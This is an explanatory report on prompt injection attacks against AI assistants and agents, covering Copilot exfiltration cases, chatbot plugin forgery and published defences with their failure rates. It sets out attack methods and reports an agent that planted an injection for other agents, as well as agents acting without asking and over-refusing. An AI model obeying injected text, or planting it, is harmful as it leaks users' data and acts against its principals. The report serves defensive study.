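By January 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. It could read an employee's mailbox and files, anyone could send that employee an email, and its answers could include images that a browser loads from the web. In the 2023 test with Expedia's plugin, a sentence on a web page had led only to an unwanted flight search, but the same kind of mistake in Copilot could leak a company's confidential documents.

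### Emails and links to Microsoft 365 Copilot

That month, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that they could steal such data with a single email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack worked without the employee opening the email or clicking on anything. The email sat in the inbox until the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot then used the employee's access to mail, files and chats to retrieve the email along with internal documents.

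The researchers had worded the email as instructions to its human recipient and never mentioned AI. Copilot followed them as though they came from the employee. It picked out the most sensitive information in its input and put it in the web address of an image. The employee's browser then requested the image, which sent the information to the attacker's server.

Microsoft had several protections against this, and the researchers got past them all. A classifier meant to catch injected instructions let the email through. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers but missed links written in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams address, would fetch material from other sites on request. The last two are ordinary faults in web software that a programmer could fix without knowing how language models work.

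Microsoft finished a patch in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reported that customers had nothing to install because Microsoft made the repair on its own side. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

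Ravia calls the central error a "scope violation", meaning that text from outside the company got the model to use data from inside it without the user's consent. This is another case of the confused deputy. The concept is useful because the email's wording looked harmless, and only its reach into other documents revealed the attack. But a strict ban on outside requests for internal data would also block ordinary work, since a customer may legitimately need a figure from an internal document. Ravia's company sells a guardrail against scope violations, so it has a commercial interest in the category.

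In June 2026 another company, Varonis, described an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that required one click. The victim received a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and text in that address became part of the prompt. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the attack could extract emails, security codes, and material from the victim's calendar and stored files. The first error in this case was in the application, which put a stranger's text where the user's question belonged.

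The attack, which Varonis named SearchLeak, also needed two familiar web bugs. One was a timing fault that let the attacker's formatting take effect before Copilot neutralised it. The other let the attacker make a server for Microsoft's Bing search engine send a request on the attacker's behalf. ThreatCluster's *SearchLeak attack turns Copilot Enterprise into an insider threat* quotes the researchers as saying that the attack would have failed if any one of these parts had been missing. Microsoft patched SearchLeak that month as CVE-2026-42824, TechRadar reported.

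On 3 December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, announced three more attacks on Copilot that required no click (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). Each began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering a legitimate request. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). A sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs, also failed to block outgoing traffic, contrary to its documentation.

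Microsoft patched the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cato knew of no affected customers, but that its researchers complained that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Their complaint is fair because, although Microsoft closed each route after a report, an outsider's email could still direct the assistant and another Microsoft service could still carry the data out. In the image version, the data reached the attacker through Bing, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). EchoLeak had used Teams in much the same way, and SearchLeak had used Bing.

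### Agents that companies build themselves

Copilot Studio, a separate Microsoft product, lets employees build their own agents without programming. In 2025 the security company Zenity copied a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with it, then emailed the copy injected instructions. The agent treated them as part of its job and replied with customer records from Salesforce, a sales database it could access. Office 365 for IT Pros, which says it is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports, called this one "sobering" in *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025).

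The agent's job was to answer email, so the researchers did not need an image to get the data out. Microsoft issued a fix within two months, according to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*. Based on its own tests, Zenity believes the fix was mainly a filter that recognised the injected text, and doubts that it made other Copilot Studio agents safe.

On 24 November 2025, Capsule Security reported another flaw, which it named ShareLeak. The malicious text came through a SharePoint form, which could be a public page where potential customers leave their details. According to CSO Online (2026), the agent treated what an attacker had typed into the form as trusted instructions and used its own access to send customer records to the attacker's server. Microsoft patched the flaw on 15 January 2026 as CVE-2026-21520. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's entry, which lists the flaw as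 not exploited.

Microsoft's record for *CVE-2026-21520* classifies the flaw as command injection, a category for programs that fail to neutralise special characters in a command. That category suits SQL injection better, because a sentence typed into a form can influence a model without any special characters.

Capsule found a similar problem in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents. According to Claw Times, Salesforce fixed the reported scenario and made human confirmation the default for actions that agents take by email. Requiring confirmation is more general than a filter because it can stop a leak even when the model has misread the form, if the person reads the message before approving it.

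Some agents fail for simpler reasons. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel-booking agent that the company's researchers built and filled with invented customers and card numbers. They gave it a "get item" tool, which they expected to limit users to one reservation at a time. When a tester asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent called the tool repeatedly and showed the card details for all three. The agent also had permission to edit bookings, including their prices, so the testers got it to change a trip's price from $1,000 to $0.

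The request for three reservations was clear, so a model better at interpreting requests would not have prevented the problem. The agent needed a check on whose reservations the customer could see and a limit on which fields the agent could edit. Quarkslab's medical assistant lacked a similar check. Tenable designed the agent, so the test doesn't show how many companies have made the same mistakes, but an employee with no security training could easily make them.

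### Web pages and documents

Anthropic designed Claude's web-fetching tool to prevent data theft. Willison explains in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* that Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, so a hostile page couldn't get Claude to add private information to an address and visit it. But the rule had an exception that let Claude follow links on pages it had already fetched.

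In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed how to exploit the exception. He built a site that supposedly needed AI assistants to identify their users. Claude complied, and its choice of links revealed the user's name, home city and employer, which it knew from earlier conversations. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it paid no reward. It then stopped the tool from following links inside fetched pages. This should work whatever a page contains, but it also means Claude can't follow links on harmless pages.

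Another flaw had no such simple fix. Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a document could influence Copilot for Word when a user wrote a new document based on it. Copilot could treat the instructions as part of the user's request, alter the draft, and copy the hidden text into it. If someone later used the new document as a source, the hidden text could affect their draft too. The attack needed only the user's permission to edit their own document, and no data had to leave the company. Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem before Måløy published it. When Willison wrote about it on 29 July 2026, no fix covered the whole class of attack.

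Coding agents also read text written by other people. Underhill (2026) reported in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden text in Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service for managing software projects, could get these agents to access sensitive data with the developer's permissions.

### Chatbots on 10,000 websites

Microsoft and Anthropic have security teams that can respond to reports like these, but a small shop that adds a chatbot to its website usually relies on a plugin from another company. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, examined 17 such plugins. They searched an archive of the public web from August 2024 and found the plugins on 10,417 sites. By April 2025 the number had grown to 17,474. The researchers visited 200 of the sites and found a chatbot that answered questions on 125 of them.

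Eight plugins, used by about 8,000 of the sites, had an ordinary software fault. With each new message, the visitor's browser also sent the earlier conversation, which the plugin didn't check for changes. A visitor could therefore add replies that the chatbot had never given and, with seven of the eight plugins, messages marked as the site owner's standing instructions.

Kaya and colleagues tried this on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin, asking each chatbot to reveal its standing instructions. A direct request worked on 1% of the sites. Adding a forged message to the conversation raised that to 55% or 56%, depending on whose message they forged. The leaks did little damage, since about three quarters of the instructions were minor variations on public templates, but they show that the forgery worked outside the laboratory.

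In a local simulation, the researchers tested whether forged messages could also get a shop's chatbot to write computer code at the owner's expense. They ran eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ten times in each setting.

| The owner's standing instructions | Request in an ordinary message | Forged chatbot reply | Forged owner's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set no firm limits | 10% | 59% | 98% |
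| Forbid unrelated tasks | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| Forbid coding by name | 0% | 15% | 24% |

The last column covers only OpenAI's five models because the others did not accept extra messages of that kind, but the effect is very large. The models were trained to prioritize the owner's instructions, and the plugins let any visitor write messages as the owner.

Stricter standing instructions did not protect the chatbot's tools. In another test, the attacker tried to make the chatbot post a chosen link to a company-wide channel. Ordinary messages succeeded 37% or 38% of the time under all three sets of instructions. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and success rates varied widely between them, so the averages are a poor guide to any current product.

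The other weakness the study found allows indirect injection. Fifteen plugins collected text from the owner's site without separating the owner's words from those of customers. The researchers randomly chose 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Thirty-six displayed customer reviews, and when the researchers asked those shops' chatbots about the reviews, 13 gave specific details from them. An attacker could therefore have posted a review to get text into these chatbots' input, although the researchers posted none and found no evidence that anyone had tried this. The true share of exposed chatbots may be higher, because the researchers asked each one at most five questions and some refused to discuss customers.

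Seven plugins made this worse by placing the collected text among the owner's instructions. To measure the effect, Kaya and colleagues simulated a shop selling water bottles. A hidden passage in a review tried to make the chatbot search for a rival's bottles and show the results to a customer. The attack succeeded 6% to 13% of the time on average, depending on the standing instructions, when the software labelled the review as a tool result, and 32% to 41% of the time when it added the review to the end of those instructions.

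The researchers reported the forgery fault in October 2024. By December, the company behind the most popular plugin had moved conversation histories to its own servers, which prevents the forgery completely. Another developer replied that some customers' workflows relied on being able to change messages, and only added a warning to the logs. The researchers also told both developers about the risk from reviews, but neither acted on it. Meanwhile, the most popular plugin had begun to let chatbots use tools. Within three months, 144 chatbots were using them, including 42 with tools that the site's own developers had defined.

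### Researchers, criminals and others

Researchers found the Copilot and Claude flaws above and reported them to the companies. For EchoLeak, ReLeak and ShareLeak, the finder or Microsoft said they knew of no real attacks. Microsoft can search its own servers' records, so such a statement from Microsoft is stronger evidence than one from a shop owner would be. Of the fifteen website plugins that collected customers' text, only two showed the owner which text the chatbot had retrieved. The EchoLeak email could also include an instruction for Copilot not to mention it as a source, so a victim might have noticed nothing.

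*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. There is also some evidence of petty abuse. According to Kaya and colleagues, the company behind the most popular website plugin banned coding when it rewrote its standard instructions, probably because users had reported people getting free programming help from their chatbots.

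At least one prompt injection attempt came from an AI agent. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing models' hacking skills with a live internet connection and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 mistook a stranger's software project for part of the exercise. Among other things, it hid a prompt injection in a bug report for other coding agents to read. The institute reported that the agent's attempts failed and said it knew of no real-world harm.

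Counts of injected text on web pages or in network traffic measure attempted attacks, most of which may achieve nothing. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to get it to reveal a secret. About 2,000 people sent about 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. A count of hostile emails to that inbox would have included thousands of attacks without showing that they all failed.

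Some injected text isn't criminal. Willison notes that job applicants now hide white text in their applications to influence the software that reads them. A low count of injections wouldn't be reassuring either, because EchoLeak needed only one email. To estimate the harm, we would also need to know how many agents read the text, how many followed it, and what their permissions let them do.

The 6,000 emails weren't a random sample of possible attacks. If they had been independent attempts of equal quality, the result would make a success rate above about 1 in 2,000 unlikely, but Willison cautions that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through. The assistant also had explicit rules against following emailed instructions, and many products lack such rules.

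### Misread meaning and ordinary faults

In all seven flaws in Microsoft's and Anthropic's products, the system treated an outsider's text as an instruction. Several of the attacks also needed a fault in ordinary code.

| Case | Text that passed for an instruction | Fault in ordinary code |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Missed link format; Teams relayed the data |
| Zenity's agent | Email | None reported |
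| ShareLeak | Form entry | Unclear; Microsoft classes the flaw as command injection |
| SearchLeak | Text in a link | Timing fault; Bing relayed the request |
| Claude's web fetching | Web page | Gap in the rule on permitted links |
| Copilot for Word | Document | None reported |
| ReLeak | Email | Sandbox failed to block traffic; Bing relayed the data |

Four of the seven clearly depended on both, because the company had already tried to restrict where data could go and the attacker had to find a flaw in the restriction. By contrast, Zenity's agent could answer the attacker's email, and Copilot for Word could write the hidden text into the next document. An attack may need no software bug only because the product had no such restriction to bypass.

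We can't judge which company's products are safest from seven cases. Six involve Microsoft, whose assistants have access to so much corporate data that researchers have good reason to test them. None of the seven used tool poisoning, but that doesn't mean it is rare. An attacker can email almost anyone, whereas a poisoned tool description works only after someone connects the tool.

Some recent flaws in agents did not depend on the model mistaking data for instructions. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Claude's extension started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but never checked that the click was real. In August, Johann Rehberger reported that he could get Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to run hostile code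 from a downloaded archive about 80% of the time. The model ran what looked like harmless code and failed to detect that this would also run the attacker's file. A model that perfectly distinguished instructions from data could still have made that mistake, so Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with limited network access and no passwords or keys inside.

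## Can descriptions and instructions be made more precise?

Most fixes to those products came after someone had found a way to attack them. Suppliers and users can also act earlier by leaving the model less to interpret. For example, a travel company can restrict what each booking field accepts, and a user can specify which Thursday they mean. These measures work best against honest mistakes, but some also limit what an attacker can do.

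### Typed inputs

Every MCP tool comes with an input schema, written in a format called JSON Schema. One for the flight-booking tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "flight_number":  { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z0-9]{2}[0-9]{1,4}$" },
    "departure_date": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$" },
    "price_eur":      { "type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 300 },
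    "payee":          { "type": "string", "enum": ["Airline A", "Airline B"] },
    "note":           { "type": "string", "maxLength": 200 }
  },
  "required": ["flight_number", "departure_date", "price_eur", "payee"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The two patterns specify the format of the flight number and the date. "Maximum" caps the price at €300, and "enum" lists the only companies the assistant may pay. The last line rules out extra fields. Ordinary code can check a call against these rules before the call is carried out.

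| Input | Code rejects | Code accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Date | "next Thursday" | 2026-12-17, when Ana meant the 10th |
| Price | 450 | 290, for a fare the user didn't want |
| Payee | A stranger's name | Airline B, when Ana suggested Airline A |
| Note | A text of 201 characters | The user's passport number |

A date for the wrong Thursday passes because it has the correct form. The travel company could remove the note field, but a passenger may need it to ask for a wheelchair, and any field that can hold such a request can also hold a passport number. The Model Context Protocol specification has a more extreme example, a database tool that accepts any SQL query as text.

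In MCP, the supplier writes the schema that contains the price ceiling, and the supplier's server has to check the inputs. A user who doesn't fully trust the travel company therefore needs the platform to apply its own limit. Even then, the company could charge more than the "price_eur" the model entered, so a limit on the payment itself is safer.

Suppliers can restrict results in the same way. If the fare must be a number, its field cannot contain a sentence addressed to the model, but a field for fare conditions can. Reference codes need a further check, because a correctly formatted code might belong to another customer's booking. The specification's guidance calls such a code "a name, not a capability" and advises servers to check the caller's permission on every call.

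A required field can even encourage a mistake when the user hasn't supplied the value. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes earlier tests in which agents tended to make up missing inputs instead of asking for them. If a booking tool requires a date, its schema can ensure that the agent fills one in, but not that anybody chose that date.

### Clearer descriptions

A tool's description also needs to explain its inputs. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that looks up share prices. Its description mentioned a "start" and an "end" but didn't name them as inputs or give a date format, so an agent asked about one month could request several years of prices. A revised description named both inputs and gave the format, which let the agent request only the dates it needed.

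In the study Shree cited, Hasan and colleagues had three language models score the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 servers. The models rated each description from 1 to 5 on its purpose, guidance on use, limitations, explanation of inputs, completeness and examples. A score below 3 counted as a defect. Companies' official servers did no better than volunteers'. PayPal's description of its invoice tool was just "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

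The researchers then had gpt-4.1-mini rewrite the tool descriptions in MCP-Universe, a set of 231 tasks in six areas such as finance and web search. They tested four models with the new descriptions. Task success rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, with gains ranging from 0.6 to 11.3. Even with the better descriptions, no model completed more than 30% of the tasks.

The paper also reports worse performance in 16.67% of cases, which is 4 of the 24 combinations of model and task area. Judging by the percentages, three of these drops came from a single task each. The fourth was larger: GLM-4.5 fell from 27.3% to 18.2% on web searches. But its earlier score came from another study that used a different search service, so the new descriptions may not have caused the drop.

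This weakness affects the gains too, because the "before" scores of three models came from that earlier study. Hasan and colleagues ran only Qwen3-Next with both versions, so the rise in its success rate from 15.6% to 21.2% is the most reliable comparison. It suggests that a good description needn't be long, because Qwen3-Next can take in less text than the other models and was given only the purpose, guidance and limitations. Qwen3-Next also needed fewer steps than before, while the other three models needed 54% to 102% more. In a separate test, leaving out the examples made no statistically significant difference.

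Anthropic describes a tool as a contract between ordinary software, which does the same thing every time, and an agent, which might call the tool, answer from memory or ask a question. A good description makes the right choice more likely, but it can't enforce that choice the way code can enforce a schema.

### Review and pinning

A clear description can still be false, so someone has to check it. A platform can do this when a supplier registers a tool, as OpenAI does for its plugin directory. It can also compare the description with the code, as Shi and colleagues' checker did for thousands of tools. If a company runs the tool on its own servers and doesn't share the code, a reviewer can only try the tool and watch what it does. Registration is also a good time to deal with repeated names, which Wang and colleagues found on most servers.

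A review goes out of date as soon as the supplier changes the description. Pinning addresses this by tying the approval to an exact text. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification does this with a tool fingerprint, a hash of the description and schema. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing even one letter changes the code. If the fingerprint no longer matches the stored one, the platform can block the tool until somebody approves the new version.

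Pinning is meant to stop a "rug pull", in which a supplier changes a tool's description after users have come to trust it. If the description was hostile from the start, pinning only preserves it. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the code, so a flight search tool could begin reserving seats while its description stayed the same. Approvers also need to see which words have changed, because most updates are probably harmless and people tend to dismiss a warning that appears with every update.

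The proposal SEP-1766 would make this kind of pinning part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004*, a design note for software that monitors MCP traffic. In late November, it was not on MCP's list of accepted and final proposals.

### What MCP requires

The specification's page on tools has detailed rules about form, but it doesn't require a description to be accurate.

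| Subject | Required | Recommended | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A valid schema; the server checks every input | The platform shows inputs to the user before a call | How strict the schema is |
| Results | They match the output schema, if there is one | The platform checks them too | Whether to have an output schema |
| Names | – | Unique within a server; the platform separates identical names from different servers | How to separate them |
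| Descriptions | – | – | Content, length and accuracy |
| Changes | – | The server notifies platforms that have subscribed | Whether anyone must approve the new version |
| Labels for a tool's behaviour | The platform distrusts them unless it trusts the server | – | Which servers to trust |

When servers offer tools with identical names, a platform needs to tell them apart by assigning its own label to each server. Adding the name each server gives itself isn't safe, because two servers may share that name as well.

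The labels in the last row are called annotations. A supplier can use them to state whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. If a supplier leaves an annotation out, the default is to assume the riskier answer.

In a post on these annotations, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) recount that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, questioned how a platform could use a label it can't trust. They settled on calling the labels hints and letting each platform decide how much weight to give them. A company's assistant can reasonably skip confirmation for a tool labelled read-only if the company runs the server itself. The assistant should ignore the same label from an unknown supplier, because a flight search that secretly reserves seats could also carry it.

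However, the maintainers say that most platforms trust a server once the user has installed it. On those platforms, the rule against trusting unknown suppliers offers little protection. The maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox when a user needs a guarantee.

### More precise requests

Users can also reduce errors by wording their requests more carefully. In Qu and colleagues' tests, stating the limits of a task almost eliminated overstepping. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), clearer instructions also raised the success rate on a single attempt from 57.6% to 68.1% for GPT-5, from 70.2% to 73.1% for Claude and from 50.8% to 55.5% for Kimi.

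For the flight, the user could replace "book the flight Ana suggested in her email" with something like this:

> Book the morning flight on Thursday 17 December that Ana suggested in her email of 2 December. Pay the airline no more than €300. Don't send any messages. Ask me if anything doesn't match.

This request identifies the email and the date, limits spending, rules out an action the task doesn't need, and covers what the assistant should do when in doubt. A request such as "sort out my trip" leaves all of that to the model. The €300 limit is still only text that the model may misread or lose in a long session, so the user should also set a spending limit in the platform if it offers one.

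Writing the longer request takes work, because the user has to open Ana's email first. The user also can't foresee every problem, such as the flight selling out during the booking. When agents in the same tests could retry with clarification, success rose further, to 73.0% for GPT-5, 77.4% for Claude and 72.7% for Kimi.

### Models that ask

A model could spare the user some of this work by asking a question at the right moment. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether eleven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, do this. The 201 tasks involved email, calendars and support tickets, and the system message instructed every model to ask a short question if a request was ambiguous. Forty-five requests were ambiguous, including one to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when she had sent two with that subject.

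In 38.8% of the runs on ambiguous requests, the model sent or changed something without asking first. The rate ranged from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. Across all models, it was 10.6% when the item stood alone and 76.1% when it belonged to a larger structure, such as an email thread or a recurring meeting. Some of these failures are debatable, because human judges reached a clear majority on 13 of the ambiguous tasks, and the majority thought a question was needed in only 10 of them.

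Models can also ask needless questions. On clear requests, Gemini 3 Flash did so least often, in 2.6% of runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro most often, in 17.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also been the most careful with ambiguous requests.

The researchers then told three of the models to stop and ask before contacting an outsider or changing anything the user hadn't named. Unauthorised changes fell by 52% to 71%, but task success fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. The scoring counted every ambiguous task as a success, so the whole loss came from the 70 clear tasks, where each model completed 15 to 19 fewer. Nobody was there to answer the models' questions. A real user could have said yes and let the task continue, so part of this loss would have been only a delay.

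Models may also notice ambiguity without mentioning it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models general-knowledge questions, many of them ambiguous. When asked whether the questions were ambiguous, most models recognised roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also flagged many clear ones. When asked to answer the questions, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time. Models asked even less often when given relevant documents. The test involved no tools, but an assistant that has just searched a mailbox also has plenty of text that seems to contain an answer, so it may be similarly unlikely to ask.

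Training could make models better at choosing when to ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes training agents to ask questions that reduce their uncertainty about the user's goal. Information gain is usually defined as

gain = H(before) − expected H(after)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 bits when the model is certain and 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely. If Ana is equally likely to have meant the 10th or the 17th, a question that settles the date reduces the uncertainty by 1 bit. If the calendar already makes the 17th 95% likely, the same question reduces it by only about 0.29 bits.

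But information gain doesn't measure how serious a mistake would be, and a sensible assistant would consider both when deciding whether to ask a question. A 5% chance of the wrong date may justify a question if the ticket is non-refundable, while an even choice between an aisle and a window seat may not.

### Dishonest suppliers and hostile emails

A supplier can write a clear description that is false. Hasan and colleagues used models to score descriptions by their text, so such a description could get full marks. Servers with better descriptions are also chosen more often, so a writing standard with no check on accuracy could help a dishonest supplier win more requests.

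Clearer tool descriptions also offer little protection against an injected email, which reaches the model later as a tool result. Typed inputs offer more, provided the platform enforces them and the payment matches them. With the schema above, a hostile email couldn't get the assistant to pay a company that isn't on the list, even if the model treated the email as genuine. It could still get the assistant to book the wrong flight or put private information in the note. The €300 ceiling applies to each call separately, so ten bookings could cost €3,000 unless the platform also limits the total.

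Clarifying questions offer less protection, because the model has to notice that something is missing before it can ask. If an email falsely says that the user has already agreed to a more expensive fare, an assistant that believes the claim has no reason to ask.

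## How far do training and filtering protect the model?

AI companies also try to stop models from following hostile emails by training them to resist injected instructions and by filtering the text they read. Attack success rates have fallen a long way. In late 2025, a single strong attack got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic reports a rate of 0.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 on a newer Gray Swan benchmark.

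The same system card (the safety report that a company publishes with a model) also describes a much more dangerous attacker, which Gray Swan trained on the test scenarios. It succeeded in 57% of attempts in coding tasks given to Fable 5.1, but all of those successes were against an older model that had taken over part of the work. A success rate therefore means little without a description of the attacker and the system under attack.

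### Marking untrusted text

The cheapest method is spotlighting, in which the platform changes untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. Hines and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft, in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tried three versions:

- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text, and the system message says to ignore any instructions in between.
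- Datamarking puts a special character between all the words, as in "The^fare^includes^one^bag", so that the mark runs through the whole text.
- Encoding converts the text into a code such as Base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

On the GPT models of the time, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. Encoding suited only the strongest models, because weaker ones made decoding mistakes. Microsoft combines spotlighting with a detector called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

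Spotlighting needs no retraining, so any developer can add it. But the model still processes the marked text, and nothing guarantees that it will follow the warning in the system message.

### Ranking instructions by source

Training can make a model give more weight to where a text comes from. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 to rank the system message first, the user second and tool results last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranked ones.

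"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) describes two kinds of training example. For instructions that fit together, the researchers split a request into parts, placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to carry out the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They treated every instruction in a tool result as conflicting. The trained model resisted attacks better, including some types that were missing from its training, but it also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks.

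On OpenAI's own tests, prompt injection now looks nearly solved for direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 99.99% against them. For indirect attacks, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that the previous generation, GPT-5.6, also resisted direct attacks better than those arriving through tools. Indirect attacks are probably harder to resist because the model can't ignore an email that it needs for the user's task.

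Ranking text by source also fails if the text arrives at the wrong level. A user who pastes a stranger's email into the chat puts it in their own turn, where instructions to the model normally appear. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text in user messages as one area where that model behaves differently from Opus 5.

### Training on injected examples

SecAlign, by Chen and colleagues (2024), trains a model on pairs of answers. The researchers take an ordinary instruction with some data and insert a second instruction into the data. The good answer carries out the user's instruction, and the bad answer carries out the inserted one. Training then makes the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely, by reducing this quantity:

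loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(good | x) / π₀(good | x) ) − log( π(bad | x) / π₀(bad | x) ) ] )

Here x is the input with the injection, π is the probability that the model gives an answer, and π₀ is that probability before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. When training starts, π equals π₀, so both inner logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1, and the good answer becomes twice as likely while the bad one becomes half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22.

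StruQ, an earlier method from the group that developed SecAlign, showed the model only good answers. SecAlign adds bad answers to teach the model what to avoid, and it brought attack success rates below 10%, even for attacks more sophisticated than those in its training data. Meta SecAlign, released in 2025, applies the method to larger Llama models that anyone can download.

If the inserted instructions in training have nothing to do with the user's task, a model can do well by ignoring whatever looks out of place, without learning much about who is allowed to give instructions. An injection that looked like part of the task could then still succeed.

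### Separate detectors

A platform can also have a second model inspect the text. Google lists content classifiers first among the protections it built around Gemini, and Anthropic uses what it calls probes to inspect tool results before Claude acts on them. A detector only has to decide whether the text contains an injection, and a company can update it without retraining the main model.

Detectors vary greatly in quality. Anthropic tested Claude for Chrome, its browser extension, with an attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 without safeguards, 7.6% with the older safeguards, and 1.4% with the improved ones. The older safeguards therefore stopped only about one in twenty of the attacks that would have worked, while the improved ones stopped more than four in five.

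Even a good detector needs to know what the user asked for, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired requests showed.

### Training against an automated attacker

Attackers change their methods, so training on a fixed set of injections goes out of date. Companies now build automated attackers and train their models against them repeatedly. Google DeepMind (2025) used one to write injections meant to extract sensitive information, then fine-tuned Gemini to ignore them and carry out the user's request. The company reported no significant loss of performance on normal tasks.

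The improvement was real but limited. SecurityWeek describes a test attack that requires no knowledge of the model's internal workings. It generates many candidate injections, drops the ones that fail and builds on the promising ones. In an email scenario, its success rate fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5.

OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, is a language model. OpenAI compared it with human testers in attacks on GPT-5.1, using scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. OpenAI then used this approach on a larger scale to train GPT-6 Astra.

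OpenAI's score of 99.79% for Astra comes from tests that use GPT-Red, so the model had already faced this type of attacker in training. A failure rate of 0.21% per attempt would give an attacker about a 3.1% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the measured success rate for 15 attempts was 8.5%. The gap may have other causes because the two tests contain different tasks, but Gray Swan's figure is the safer guide because it comes from outside OpenAI.

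### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

A fixed test set contains attacks written before the defence existed, so the developer can study them and adjust the defence until it stops them. Real attackers, however, can change their attacks after studying the defence.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025), a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The group attacked each defence adaptively, using a loop that proposes an attack, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next attempt. Depending on the defence, they ran the loop with gradients (which require access to the model's internal numbers), reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, or people.

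The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses. They succeeded in over 95% of cases against spotlighting and 96% against Meta SecAlign. Three of the four detectors let through at least 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. In a competition, more than 500 participants collectively found a successful attack in every scenario.

These attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack. They could make many attempts without anyone blocking their account, and some could inspect the model's internals. The study also tested defences mostly one at a time, while a commercial product combines several. Even so, it shows that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed test can be almost useless for predicting how a defence will perform against a determined attacker.

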